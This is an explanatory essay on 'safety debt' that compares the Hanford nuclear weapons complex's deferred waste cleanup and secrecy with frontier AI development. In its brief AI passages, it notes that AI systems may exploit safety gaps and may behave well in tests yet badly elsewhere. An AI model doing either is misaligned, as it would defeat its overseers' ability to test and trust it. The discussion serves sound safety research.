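# Deferred safety costs in the nuclear weapons race and in frontier AI development

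## What is safety debt, and what was the nuclear weapons complex?

Safety debt is the deferred cost of closing the gaps between the safety measures a system has and those it needs. The term comes from software engineering, but the practice is much older. It tempts governments and companies most when they are racing a rival to a new technology. The best documented case is the American nuclear weapons complex, the network of sites that made the materials and parts for the country's nuclear weapons from 1942 on. The United States built the first atomic bomb in about three years and tens of thousands of warheads in the decades that followed. The Cold War left it with a cleanup bill that the government estimated in 2025 at more than half a trillion dollars. Some researchers now argue that the companies developing the most capable artificial intelligence are running up a similar debt.

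### The debt metaphor

In *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, Ward Cunningham (1992) used the debt metaphor to explain why a small team of programmers kept rewriting a program that already worked. The program helped investors manage short-term securities, and the team had built it piece by piece from a prototype. "Shipping first time code is like going into debt," Cunningham wrote. A little debt speeds up the work if the programmers soon repay it with a rewrite. Until they do, every minute they spend on code that is not quite right counts as interest, and a large enough debt can bring a whole engineering organisation to a halt. In this analogy, the older method of designing the entire program before writing any code meant paying the full price in advance.

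Engineers came to call this technical debt, and many of them consider a moderate amount acceptable. 18F's *What is technical debt* (2015), an explainer from a software office inside the US government, advises teams not to aim for a product with no debt. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by D. Sculley and colleagues at Google, applied the idea to machine learning. A machine-learning system takes its behaviour from data, so a change to one input can shift the results everywhere else. This means a team can build up debt even when all its code looks tidy.

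Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser extended the idea of technical debt to safety in *Discovering, Analyzing, and Managing Safety Stories in Agile Projects* (2018), which describes Dronology, a system for flying several small drones at once in emergencies such as river rescues. The team worked in short cycles, each ending in a usable release. Early releases let many drones fly together before the team had a collision avoidance method it trusted, so the team added a stopgap rule that flight routes must not overlap. Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser called what remained safety debt, meaning "unfulfilled safety obligations caused by prioritization decisions" that get a working release out before it meets its safety requirements.

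Wallich and Douglas (2026), in *Position: We Must Proactively Address AI Safety Debt*, widened the term. For them AI safety debt is what it would cost to bring the safety approach that an AI system has up to the one it needs, counting all the gaps that have built up along the way. They argue that this debt is growing fast, because developers racing for near-term capabilities adopt safety measures that will not scale to more advanced and less transparent models. They also give four reasons why it is harder to manage than the software kind:

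- The capabilities of AI systems, and the settings in which people use them, shift unpredictably.
- Closing a gap may require an answer to an open scientific problem.
- The harm falls largely on third parties.
- Adversaries, and AI systems themselves, may actively exploit a gap.

The third reason departs furthest from Cunningham's 1992 original, in which the firm that shipped hasty code also had to deal with the consequences. Wallich and Douglas want developers to keep a written register of their debts, as a company keeps accounts.

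The vocabulary is spreading, but its meaning has not settled. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) reviews 60 studies and sorts 31 types of AI technical debt by root cause. It also draws 34 guidelines from the review for preventing or reducing such debt, 26 on security and only 8 on safety. This split may depend more on which problems engineers already know how to handle than on which ones matter.

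In a made-up example, a company buries a chemical tank without a second wall. The wall would have cost $1 million at the time. This is the principal, the cost of closing a safety gap when it first appears. Ten years later, adding the wall costs $4 million because the company has to empty the tank, dig around it and build in a confined space. The extra $3 million is interest, the increase over time in the cost of closing the gap. (Cunningham used "interest" slightly differently, to mean the extra daily effort of working with poor code.) Meanwhile, the tank has had a 2 percent chance each year, or about 18 percent over the ten years, of a leak that would do $50 million of harm to the town next door. Exposure is the chance of harm while the gap stays open multiplied by the size of the harm, which here is roughly $9 million.

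In this example, exposure is the largest of the three figures, and it appears nowhere in the company's accounts. Repayment does not cancel it, because a wall built in year ten does not help a town whose wells were contaminated in year six. Interest can be negative. If someone invents a cheap liner in year five, the company saves money by having waited, although the town carried the risk in the meantime.

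### Postponed, overlooked and unsolved problems

A safety gap can exist because the builders knowingly put the work off, because they didn't notice it was needed, or because nobody yet knew how to do it. The drone project had examples close to all three. The team knowingly postponed collision avoidance. It learned only from a test flight, in which a drone fell 30 metres to the ground, that a new operator might take manual control with the throttle fully down. The obvious fix was to have the drone hover during the handover, but this was hard to reconcile with an existing rule that a human must be able to take control immediately. The team considered training, checklists, audible warnings and interlocks, found none of them perfect, and was still working on the design when Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser wrote.

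The software engineer Martin Fowler made part of this distinction in *Technical Debt Quadrant*, which classifies debt as deliberate or inadvertent and as prudent or reckless. A team that knows good practice but goes "quick and dirty" takes on deliberate debt, which Fowler considers usually reckless because people misjudge how soon good design starts to save time. A team ignorant of good practice takes on reckless debt without realising it. Fowler also thought that careful teams inevitably take on some debt without realising it. The quadrant has no separate category for problems beyond anyone's knowledge, which seldom matter much in ordinary business software.

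The origin of a safety gap matters a great deal, and the two definitions treat it differently. The 2018 definition covers only gaps that result from a decision about priorities. The 2026 definition covers any gap, so an unsolved scientific problem counts alongside a test that somebody skipped to meet a deadline. The broader definition is sensible for estimating how much work remains but poorly suited to assigning blame, because nobody can postpone the use of a method that does not exist. Builders can, however, decide to postpone the research that might produce the method, or to go ahead without it. Ignorance can also be a decision if the builders had reason to look and chose not to.

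The nuclear record contains all of these cases, often at a single site. Thomas Grumbly, who was in charge of the cleanup in the mid-1990s, wrote in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Closing the Circle on the Splitting of the Atom* (1996) that dealing with the waste had mostly been "postponed into the indefinite future". But the same book says that for many of the contamination problems, no safe or effective technology was available even then. Distinguishing the postponed work from the unsolved problems requires knowing what the complex made and how.

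### How plutonium is made

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, whose atoms split when struck by a neutron and release more neutrons, making a chain reaction possible. The two materials used were plutonium and uranium rich in the isotope uranium-235. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, and almost all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. The two isotopes are chemically alike, so separating them takes huge plants and enormous amounts of energy. Reactors make plutonium from uranium, and because plutonium is a different element, chemists can separate it from the uranium with acids and solvents. Chemical separation made plutonium attractive to the wartime planners, but it also produced most of the waste.

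Production began with miners digging roughly 1,000 tons of uranium ore for each kilogram of plutonium in the American arsenal. Mills extracted a uranium concentrate and left behind sand-like tailings, which were bulky but only slightly radioactive. Refineries turned the concentrate into metal, and factories shaped the metal into rods or short slugs and sealed them in aluminium or, later, zirconium.

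The slugs then went into a reactor. At Hanford, in Washington State, the reactors were large cubes of graphite blocks with horizontal channels for the fuel and cooling water. Inside, uranium-235 atoms split and gave off neutrons, some of which turned uranium-238 into plutonium-239. The splitting also produced hundreds of lighter radioactive isotopes, called fission products. Workers gradually pushed the slugs through the channels until they dropped out at the far side, then kept them in pools of water while the most intense radioactivity decayed.

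Each pass through a reactor converted only a small fraction of the uranium into plutonium. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, workers at the two production sites had to process hundreds of thousands of tons of uranium to obtain about 100 metric tons of plutonium. They extracted it by chemical separation, dissolving the irradiated metal in acid and then using other chemicals to draw out the plutonium and, in most of the plants, the leftover uranium. Operators worked by remote control behind lead glass and thick concrete, in long buildings called canyons, because even a small amount of the fission products would have quickly killed an unshielded worker.

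The acid, the added chemicals and nearly all of the fission products remained. The volume was large because the operators had to dissolve the whole slug to recover the tiny part of it that was plutonium. At Hanford and Savannah River they also neutralised the acid so that carbon-steel tanks could hold it. Over time the contents settled into the mixture of highly radioactive liquid, sludge and salt known as tank waste. By the mid-1990s the Department of Energy was storing about 100 million gallons (380,000 cubic metres) of high-level waste, most of it in 243 underground tanks in Washington, South Carolina, Idaho and New York.

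That volume depended on the method Hanford used to process its fuel. Its first method, the bismuth phosphate process, dated from the war, and two more efficient ones, REDOX and PUREX, followed in the 1950s. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Linking Legacies* (1997) reports that the waste from each unit of dissolved metal fell by a factor of about 100 between 1945 and 1960. From 1952 to 1958 Hanford also ran a plant to recover uranium from its waste tanks.

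Separation plants also discharged billions of gallons of lightly contaminated water directly into the ground. Separation was by far the dirtiest step in building a bomb, accounting for more than 85 percent of the radioactivity in the waste and 71 percent of the contaminated water that the U.S. Department of Energy counted in 1997. Assembling finished weapons added very little, partly because the radioactive parts arrived sealed.

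High-level waste becomes easier to handle as it decays. After 100 years it gives off about a tenth as much heat and radiation as it did at first, and after 300 years about a thousandth. But some of its isotopes last far longer, so it has to stay isolated from people and groundwater for many thousands of years.

### The sites and the agencies

Hundreds of places contributed to the weapons programme, from uranium mines in New Mexico to warehouses in New York. At its peak the complex had 16 major facilities, and these five matter most for the history of its safety debt:

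| Site | Main work | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Hanford, Washington | Plutonium: nine production reactors, fuel fabrication and chemical separation | First reactor 1944, last reactor closed 1987 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Plutonium and tritium (a gas that boosts a weapon's explosive power): five reactors, two separation canyons | Founded 1951, reactors stopped 1988 |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Uranium enrichment, later also weapon parts of uranium and lithium | Enrichment from the Second World War to 1987 |
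| Rocky Flats, Colorado | Plutonium cores, or "triggers", for warheads | 1952 to 1989 |
| Fernald, Ohio | Uranium refining, and uranium metal for the reactors | 1952 to 1989 |

The plants differed greatly in size and surroundings, according to *Complex Cleanup* (1991), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Hanford took up about 360,000 acres of dry plain beside the Columbia River. Savannah River covered 192,000 acres, mostly wooded, and had more than 50 underground waste tanks, each as big as the dome of the Capitol. Fernald occupied only 1,450 acres among farms 20 miles from Cincinnati, and Rocky Flats stood close to the suburbs of Denver. Distance from cities could therefore protect the public from only some of the plants.

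The Army was the complex's first owner. In 1942 its Corps of Engineers set up the Manhattan Engineer District, better known as the Manhattan Project, which built Oak Ridge, Hanford and the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. After the war, Congress wanted atomic energy under civilian control, and it transferred the sites to a new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The AEC built most of the rest of the complex in the early 1950s. It owned the large plants, while private contractors ran them and employed most of the workers, typically more than 100,000 people at a time.

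The AEC produced nuclear materials and also set and enforced the safety rules for their production, an arrangement called self-regulation. In 1975 Congress abolished the AEC and divided its duties. Commercial nuclear power got a separate regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but the weapons complex went to the Energy Research and Development Administration and then, in 1977, to the new Department of Energy (DOE), which owns it today. DOE created an office for the cleanup in 1989, the year Rocky Flats stopped production. The National Nuclear Security Administration, a semi-autonomous agency within DOE, has run the weapons work since 2000.

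### Alignment and the frontier AI companies

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, and act well in situations their instructions don't cover. It is difficult because developers train modern AI systems on data instead of writing rules for their behaviour, and a system that behaves well in tests may still behave badly elsewhere. The problem is most pressing for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Academic, think-tank and industry experts introduced the term "frontier AI" in a July 2023 white paper, and some of them explained in Lawfare that they meant models whose abilities could be dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. Current usage is often looser. The leading developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta and xAI also compete in the United States, as do DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in China.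 Much alignment research takes place inside the companies that build the models.

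## How did the rush to produce plutonium push safety work into the future?

Hanford's builders put off safety work by taking shortcuts that they expected to last only as long as the war. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted plutonium as early as possible and believed that waiting for a perfect plan before each important step would doom the effort. Hanford's plutonium was used in the first nuclear test in July 1945 and in the Nagasaki bomb in August. But many of the shortcuts stayed in use for decades, while the site grew from three reactors to nine.

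### Wartime shortcuts, 1943 to 1945

Engineers normally test a chemical process in a pilot plant before they build the factory. According to *A Short History of Hanford Waste Generation, Storage, and Release* (Gephart, 2003), the Manhattan Project bypassed the usual pilot-scale steps to save time. A small plant in Tennessee was a prototype, but Groves later wrote that Hanford had to go ahead without extensive laboratory research or experience at an intermediate scale. Hanford's first reactor and first separation plant were both running by late 1944, less than two years after Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago showed that a controlled chain reaction was possible. The project put off studying how the waste behaved, and the operators did much of that work while the full-size plant was already filling tanks.

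The original plan was to leave irradiated fuel in cooling pools for 60 to 65 days before dissolving it. When demand for plutonium rose, operators sometimes waited only 30 to 60 days, and Gephart cites indirect evidence that in 1945 they processed some fuel after less than three weeks. The shorter wait mattered most for iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid gland and loses half its radioactivity every eight days. About 0.6 percent of it remains after 60 days, 7 percent after 30 days and 16 percent after three weeks. The fuel cooled for the shortest time therefore carried nearly 30 times as much iodine-131 into the plant as planned, and some of it left through the stacks in releases that the government kept secret for decades. Because iodine-131 decays within months, this shortcut left nothing to clean up, and almost all the harm came from the exposure of people downwind.

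The most radioactive waste went into underground tanks. Workers built 64 during the war, each a single steel shell encased in concrete, with an expected life of 20 years. They used carbon steel because stainless steel was scarce, so operators had to neutralise the acidic waste with large amounts of sodium hydroxide. Gephart (2010), in *A short history of waste management at the Hanford Site*, attributes the high alkali and salt content of the tank liquids to this treatment. According to *The Builders*, an online account of Hanford's construction, site managers lowered the inspection standards for welds because they feared the tanks would not be ready in time. The National Academies' *Hanford Site Background* adds that the single-shell tanks had no system for detecting leaks. Building the tanks this way saved steel and months of work, but it meant that later operators would have to empty or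 replace every wartime tank by the mid-1960s.

Operators released the less radioactive liquids into the ground. According to *Legend and Legacy* (Gerber, 1992), Herbert Parker, Hanford's chief health physicist (the scientist responsible for radiation protection), called this a "temporary but necessary expedient" that avoided the "absurd costs" of more tanks and evaporators. The liquids first went into natural hollows, until the resulting swamps gave higher radiation readings than operators wanted. From the spring of 1945 operators poured the liquids down wells, but these brought the contamination close to groundwater and often clogged with sand. In 1947 they turned to cribs, buried wooden structures from which liquid seeped into the soil. Each change addressed a fault in the previous method while still avoiding the expense of containing the liquid.

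Hanford spent money on safety during the war, mostly on measurement. In the first eight months of 1945 its staff read more than a million pocket radiation detectors, and they set up regular surveys of river water and groundwater. Weather forecasters told operators when the wind would best disperse the gases from dissolving fuel. By 1950 the health physics division took up 4 percent of the site's budget and staff. These programmes protected workers and showed managers where contamination was spreading, as they did with the swamps. Containment would often have interfered with production, which measurement seldom did.

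### Peacetime growth and the shortage of tank space

Japan's surrender removed the deadline. By the end of 1946 Hanford had cut the power of two reactors and shut down the third, and its contractor workforce had fallen from 10,000 to 5,000. The lull lasted until August 1947 and was the easiest time to replace the wartime arrangements, but the Army saw itself as a caretaker and made little use of it. Washington's only guidance to Groves was to run the plants as he thought best, and many of the project's researchers left for lack of challenging work. By late 1946 half of the 64 waste tanks were full and the others were 40 percent full. That year Hanford began discharging waste from the tanks into the soil to make room for more.

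The new Atomic Energy Commission chose to expand Hanford, adding two reactors and 42 tanks between 1947 and 1949. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the Korean War began the following June. Hanford gained another reactor and 18 tanks by 1952, then two more reactors and 21 tanks by 1955. The ninth and last reactor opened in 1963, and the last four single-shell tanks, built in 1963 and 1964, brought the total to 149. Operators also raised the power of the eight older reactors to nearly ten times the wartime level.

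Chemists made separation much cleaner over the same period. The last column of the table is Gephart's figure for the waste from each tonne of fuel multiplied by the amount of fuel each process handled.

| Process | Years | Waste per tonne of fuel (gallons) | Fuel processed (tonnes) | Implied waste (million gallons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bismuth phosphate | 1944–1956 | about 8,000 | 8,100 | 65 |
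| REDOX | 1952–1967 | 4,000, later 500 | 22,400 | 11 to 90 |
| PUREX | 1956–1972, 1983–1990 | 264 to 1,300 | 66,400 | 18 to 86 |

PUREX produced between a sixth and a thirtieth as much waste per tonne as the wartime process but handled eight times as much fuel, so its total waste may have been anywhere from well below to somewhat above that of the wartime process. Single operations varied far more than these averages. The National Academies give extremes of 25,000 gallons per ton for the wartime process and 50 for PUREX. Even the highest combined total in the table, about 240 million gallons, is less than half of the 525 million gallons of tank waste that Gephart reports for 1944 to the late 1980s. The estimates are rough, but other operations evidently added a great deal of waste, and recovering uranium from old waste was probably one of the largest sources.

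The newer processes also produced waste with more radioactivity per gallon. REDOX started up in January 1952, and by that summer the waste in one group of tanks was boiling from its own heat. The cooling equipment, which was not designed for boiling waste, froze and broke the following winter and left a swamp of contaminated water. Hanford then fitted the tanks under construction with stirring and condensing equipment, again learning from full-scale operation seven years after the war.

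When tanks ran short, managers built more of them and also released more liquid to the soil. Gerber writes that in the early 1950s managers put some waste in the ground that they had originally meant for tanks, because space was tight. Between 1946 and 1958, Hanford intentionally discharged 120 to 130 million gallons of tank waste, some of it treated to remove particular isotopes and some untreated.

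Discharging waste instead of storing it in tanks saved Hanford a modest amount. In *Liquid Process Waste Disposal and Reclamation*, a report to the AEC by industrial and government chemists, Grebe, Matheson and colleagues (1948) put the cost of storing and handling waste at Hanford at 23 to 34 cents a gallon. At that price, keeping all the discharged waste in tanks would have cost roughly $28 million to $44 million, or around a tenth of the $350 million spent on the 1947 to 1949 expansion. This is a fair first guess at the money saved, but it may understate the difficulty of storing the waste, since steel, construction crews and time were also scarce.

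In return for that saving, Hanford put about 275,000 tonnes of chemicals into the soil, along with a poorly known amount of radioactivity. One estimate is 60,000 curies (a unit of radioactivity), but it covers little except caesium-137. The National Academies give an upper figure of 4.7 million curies. The site also poured more than 400 billion gallons of cooling and process water into the ground, most of it clean or slightly contaminated. This created mounds in the water table, up to 85 feet high in one area, and pushed contamination from other sources towards the Columbia River. Tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that moves as fast as the groundwater, reached the river about 20 years after disposal.

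The number of curies is uncertain because Hanford also put off recording and sorting its waste. It kept no detailed records of its soil discharges, and before 1970 workers buried solid waste with little attempt to sort it or make it retrievable. Recording and separating waste on the day of burial costs little, but learning the same facts decades later requires drilling and sampling. In 1999, groundwater at one burial ground from the 1960s turned out to contain tritium at up to 400 times the drinking water standard.

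### Later fixes and the waste they left

Some of the worst problems in the tanks come from attempts to correct earlier shortcuts. The wartime separation process discarded the uranium along with the fission products, and by the early 1950s much of the country's uranium supply was in Hanford's tanks. From 1952 to 1958 workers sluiced out the old waste and extracted the uranium with a solvent. This produced unexpectedly large volumes of chemically complicated waste, which also needed tank space. To free some of it, chemists added ferrocyanide and nickel, which made the radioactive caesium settle to the bottom, and operators ran much of the remaining liquid into the ground. In 1992 Gerber counted 24 tanks known to contain ferrocyanide and listed both the tanks and the discharges among the difficult tasks of the cleanup.

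Evaporation was a better fix. Hanford opened two evaporators in 1951 and larger ones in the 1970s to boil water out of the waste and save space. According to the National Academies, about 280 million gallons of condensed vapour went into the soil, containing only some 3,000 curies. But the remaining waste became thicker, and when workers later pumped the liquid out of the ageing tanks, sludge and hard salt cake stayed behind.

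From 1967 to 1985 workers removed caesium and strontium from the tanks. This made the remaining waste cooler and less radioactive, so more liquid could be discharged to the soil, which made room in the tanks for new waste. Workers sealed the two elements in 1,936 steel capsules and stored them in pools of water beside one of the wartime separation plants. In 2003 the capsules held about 130 million curies, two-thirds as much as all the tanks combined, and they too were awaiting permanent disposal.

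These measures, along with the soil discharges and the leaks, reduced 525 million gallons of tank waste to 54 million by 2003. Most of what left the tanks was water and dissolved salts, so the 90 percent cut in volume is a poor measure of the remaining hazard. The tanks still contained about 195 million curies of radioactivity and 220,000 tonnes of chemicals.

The fixes also mixed waste from different processes. Colburn and Peterson (2021), in *A History of Hanford Tank Waste, Implications for Waste Treatment and Disposal*, explain that three separation processes, uranium recovery and the removal of fission products have left waste that varies from tank to tank. Its composition affects both the planned conversion to glass and the treatment needed beforehand. In 1945, a treatment plant would have had to handle waste from only one process. Delay therefore made the waste chemically harder to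 treat, and the problem grew each time operators made room in the tanks by adding or removing something.

The practice of storing material to be dealt with later lasted until production ended. Between 1975 and 1989, Hanford moved 2,100 tonnes of irradiated fuel from its last reactor into two old concrete basins near the river, left over from closed reactors. PUREX shut down before it could process this fuel. Some of the fuel corroded, and leaking water carried radioactivity into the soil and groundwater. Workers did not finish removing the fuel until 2004.

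### The leaks

The first tank to fail was about ten years old, half its expected life. Accounts of the leak differ. Gephart writes that the site first suspected a leak in 1956 and confirmed one in 1959, while Gerber treats the 1956 leak as confirmed and puts it at 55,000 gallons. The National Academies estimate about 10,000 gallons. Because the tanks had no detectors, operators inferred leaks from a falling liquid level or from radiation in nearby dry wells.

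Of the 149 single-shell tanks, 67 (45 percent) were known or suspected to have leaked by 2003. The largest known leak, of 115,000 gallons, came in 1973 from a wartime tank well past its 20-year life. Estimates of the total leaked range from 750,000 to 1.5 million gallons, only about 1 percent of the volume of tank waste that Hanford deliberately put into the ground. The leaks were more significant in radioactivity than in volume, releasing between 450,000 and 1.8 million curies. The leaked waste also moved deeper than the government first acknowledged.

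### Warnings inside the AEC

The AEC heard about the waste problem early. In a 1948 report quoted in Gephart's 2010 history, Williams warned that the current way of disposing of waste, "if continued for decades, presents the gravest of problems". A committee of Grebe and colleagues toured Hanford in August 1948 and reported on 7 October that 23 million gallons were in storage at a cost of about $3 million a year. The committee said so little had changed because research workers found waste less attractive than fundamental science, the groups who did study it were "subject to the necessities of production" and rarely finished, and contractors might be tempted to do only what their contracts required.

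Grebe and colleagues did not call for a halt. They saw good arguments for and against the cribs, and thought using them might be safe for some years, since radioactivity had not spread more than about 100 feet down or 300 feet sideways. But they wanted the AEC to concentrate radioactive waste and keep it under control instead of diluting it. Their top priority was to remove the radioactivity from the liquid going to the cribs. They also asked for REDOX waste treatment to start on the same day as the REDOX plant, and for one long-range research programme to serve all the sites.

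The AEC followed little of this advice. The two evaporators of 1951 were a partial answer, but REDOX opened with tanks that could not handle its boiling waste, and Hanford was still using cribs and similar drains late in the century. According to a history by the Idaho National Laboratory, the AEC's laboratories voted in 1948 to solve their disposal problems separately rather than through a common programme, and the AEC agreed.

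In the same month, another group of advisers considered a much more drastic step, closing Hanford temporarily. The Harvard Crimson's *US Failed to Reveal Radiation Hazards* (1989) describes a Senate staff report on the October 1948 meeting of an AEC advisory committee. The committee knew enough about Hanford's radiation releases to worry about workers' health, but it decided not to recommend the closure. This was probably the biology and medicine committee, since the Atomic Energy Commission's *Minutes, Advisory Committee for Biology and Medicine* (1948) record a meeting that October at Richland, the town beside Hanford.

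Later warnings had mixed results. A 1956 study persuaded Hanford's managers to build no more reactors that returned their cooling water straight to the river, but they kept raising the power of the eight they had. In 1958 the site completed its first comprehensive waste plan, which included immobilising the tank waste. Nobody carried it out, partly because the space programme and hospitals wanted isotopes and many officials had come to see the waste as a source of them. In early 1959 Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy held five days of public hearings on radioactive waste, partly to ask whether there was enough research.

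The Idaho National Laboratory's *A Question of Mission* describes the most critical review, which a National Academy of Sciences committee carried out for the AEC in 1966. The committee found that the four main storage sites each used different standards and even different definitions of high-level waste. It judged all four locations geologically poor and suggested starting again elsewhere. The AEC did not publish the report, and the public saw it only when Senator Frank Church of Idaho put it in the Congressional Record. The AEC had grounds for doubting the report, because the committee had not visited Hanford or the Idaho site before writing it and, after examining both, told the AEC that neither was creating a hazard.

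### Which wartime choices survived the war?

The wartime choices are easy to defend on their own, because the country was at war, stainless steel was short, and nobody had ever run such a plant. Building tanks with a 20-year life was reasonable in 1944 if their owners meant to replace them by 1964. There is no record of a tank leaking during the war, although some pipes and fittings did. In October 1948, Hanford was storing 23 million gallons, only about 4 percent of the tank waste it would eventually generate. Most of the waste dates from peacetime, so the wartime emergency cannot excuse most of the deferred safety work.

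Hanford gave up some of its shortcuts. It stopped using the surface swamps in 1945 and most of the disposal wells by 1947. By around 1960, fuel was cooling for an average of 200 to 250 days, more than three times as long as the wartime plan. Longer cooling required more room in the pools, but it delayed the plutonium only once, because after the first wait fuel left the pools as fast as it entered.

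Hanford continued its expensive wartime shortcuts after the war. It built 85 of its 149 single-shell tanks in those years, including four that it started after confirming a leak in 1959. It also deliberately discharged tank waste into the soil, almost all of it in peacetime. Five of the eight reactors that returned their cooling water to the Columbia River were also built after the war. Those eight released about 110 million curies into the river, although nearly two-thirds of this came from an isotope with a half-life of 2.6 hours. The ninth reactor recirculated much of its cooling water, but the older ones kept discharging theirs until they closed.

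Ignorance explains part of this. In 1948 nobody had a proven way to turn Hanford's tank waste into a permanent solid, and the soil did hold plutonium well. But adding a second steel wall to the tanks required no new discovery, and other AEC laboratories already held themselves to a stricter standard. The Knolls laboratory in New York was designing an evaporation plant to keep all radioactivity out of the Mohawk River. Mound Laboratory in Ohio was about to open a plant that would shrink its waste by a factor of about a million. Both laboratories produced tiny volumes of waste compared with Hanford, and neither had hundreds of square miles of desert. Groves's team had picked an isolated site partly to protect the public from accidents, and the isolation then made it easier to tolerate routine disposal in the soil.

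Cold War officials believed they faced an emergency. In March 1947 the Joint Chiefs of Staff judged the supply of weapons inadequate, and the Soviet test of 1949 came as a shock. Gerber, writing for the Department of Energy, credits Hanford's output with helping to win the Cold War. Even if she is right, Hanford may not have needed the shortcuts to achieve that output, because the extra tanks would have cost little compared with the reactors.

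The timing of the repairs suggests that production had been the main obstacle. In January 1964 President Lyndon Johnson announced that the country needed less plutonium, and by 1971 all eight of the older reactors had closed. Hanford started building double-shell tanks in 1968 and had 28 of them by 1986. Gephart reported in 2010 that none had leaked. By 1968 the oldest single-shell tanks had outlasted their expected life, and workers were still pumping liquid out of the single-shell tanks in 2003.

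## What did secrecy add, and how did the costs come to light?

In April 1948 the AEC's Safety and Industrial Health Advisory Board told the commission to expect outside scrutiny. It wrote that the commission's discharges "will soon be public property" and that public health would be "a very severe critic". According to excerpts that the U.S. Department of Energy printed in 1996, the board also found almost no regular records of pollution in the streams below the plants. The board expected disclosure soon, but Hanford's records of its releases did not become public until 1986, 38 years later.

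The pressure to produce plutonium is enough to explain most of Hanford's shortcuts. But secrecy shut out the people most likely to object: outside regulators, neighbours, workers and engineers at other sites. It also let officials hide facts that would have embarrassed them or cost them money.

### Self-regulation

The AEC's self-regulation rested on the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. According to a speaker on a legal panel printed by the Environmental Law Reporter (1992), defence was then seen as a matter for the federal government alone, and states did not normally intervene in it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies but kept self-regulation for the weapons plants. It let the AEC write whatever rules it thought necessary to protect health, and the government later argued that states could write no such rules. Information about producing nuclear material was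 secret from the moment anyone created it, unless the AEC decided otherwise, so an outside inspector would have needed the AEC's permission even to learn what a plant was doing.

Self-regulation could work when the AEC's own staff wanted a change. In 1947 an advisory panel told the new commission that "the degree of risk justified in wartime is no longer appropriate". The chair of a working group on stack gases added that, for the present, only a limit of zero would be satisfactory. By 1949 Hanford had cut its daily releases of iodine-131 to a thousandth of their wartime peak, according to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), which President Bill Clinton set up in 1994 to investigate secret Cold War tests. It did so through longer cooling, filters and attention to the weather, without an outside regulator. But iodine was the most immediate danger. Hanford could store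 most of its other waste and deal with it later, and nobody outside the AEC had the authority to ask when it would do so.

The AEC and DOE did much less about chemical waste at Y-12, the Oak Ridge plant that made uranium and lithium parts for weapons. By 1984, chromium, mercury, cadmium and PCBs (toxic industrial chemicals) from Y-12 were reaching groundwater and local streams. DOE acknowledged that it had no permit from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) or the state of Tennessee to treat, store or dispose of hazardous waste. The plant's 1974 water permit covered only four discharge points, apparently because the EPA used to measure pollution at a site's boundary. Inside the boundary, more than 200 pipes emptied into one creek. These facts come from federal judge Taylor's (1984) ruling in *Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation, Inc. v. Hodel*, which ended DOE's exclusive control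 over such waste.

### The Green Run and the neighbours

The best-known secret release at Hanford was deliberate. After the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, the United States wanted to know how much plutonium the Soviets were making. A separation plant gives off radioactive iodine and xenon when it dissolves irradiated fuel, so the Air Force hoped to detect Soviet plants by these gases. It had tested its instruments at Hanford the previous winter, but they could not detect the gases more than two miles away because Hanford's emissions had fallen so much. In October 1949 the Air Force, the AEC and General Electric, which ran the site, agreed to raise those emissions for one night.

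Early on 3 December 1949, operators dissolved fuel that had cooled for only 16 days, rather than the 90 to 100 days that had become common. The name Green Run refers to this "green" fuel. The shorter wait alone left about 600 times as much iodine-131 in the fuel. The operators also did not run the scrubbers, which normally caught about 90 percent of the iodine.

ACHRE put the release at roughly 8,000 curies of iodine-131. A later reanalysis, *Green Run*, estimated 11,000 curies, give or take 3,000. In *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, gave a total of almost 28,000 curies for all the radioactive material released.

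The weather was much worse than the planners had wanted. The gases stayed around the site for several days, and radioactivity on nearby plants reached 400 times the level Hanford then considered safe for livestock over the long term. Herbert Parker, by then Hanford's manager, called the risk to personnel negligible but wrote that his radiation safety staff would resist a repeat. An aircraft detected the gases more than 100 miles away, but ACHRE found no mention of the Green Run in the Air Force's classified histories of its atomic intelligence work and could not establish that the test had been very useful.

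The government kept the Green Run secret until 1986, so people downwind had no chance to stay indoors, change what they ate or leave for a few days. A warning in 1949 would have been less useful than it sounds, because nobody yet knew that people took in most of their iodine-131 through milk. Hanford also released about 685,000 curies of iodine-131 during routine plutonium production between 1944 and 1947, more than 80 times as much as in the Green Run. The neighbours didn't know about those releases either.

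Hanford's staff sometimes deceived local residents to preserve secrecy. In 1946 a Hanford biologist, Karl Herde, toured local farms with two security agents, who introduced him as Dr George Herd of the Department of Agriculture. He told farmers that he was testing an instrument for measuring the "health and vigor" of their animals, but he was measuring radioactive iodine in the animals' thyroids. He held the probe in place while the agents distracted the owners. During the war, General Groves had refused to let the contractor practice evacuating Hanford's camp because it would have ruined the project's security.

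Secrecy about the Columbia River lasted longer. In 1954 Parker warned that Hanford might have to close parts of the river to fishing, and he and others noted that the public could react badly. Officials also feared that figures for radioactivity in the river would reveal how much plutonium Hanford was producing. For both reasons, Hanford published no measurements or warning about the fish until many years later.

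### What the sites kept from each other

The AEC compared the Manhattan Project to a warship with watertight compartments that kept a single torpedo from sinking it. Workers learned only what they needed for their own jobs, so that one spy or careless talker could not give away the whole project. The weapons complex kept this rule throughout the Cold War.

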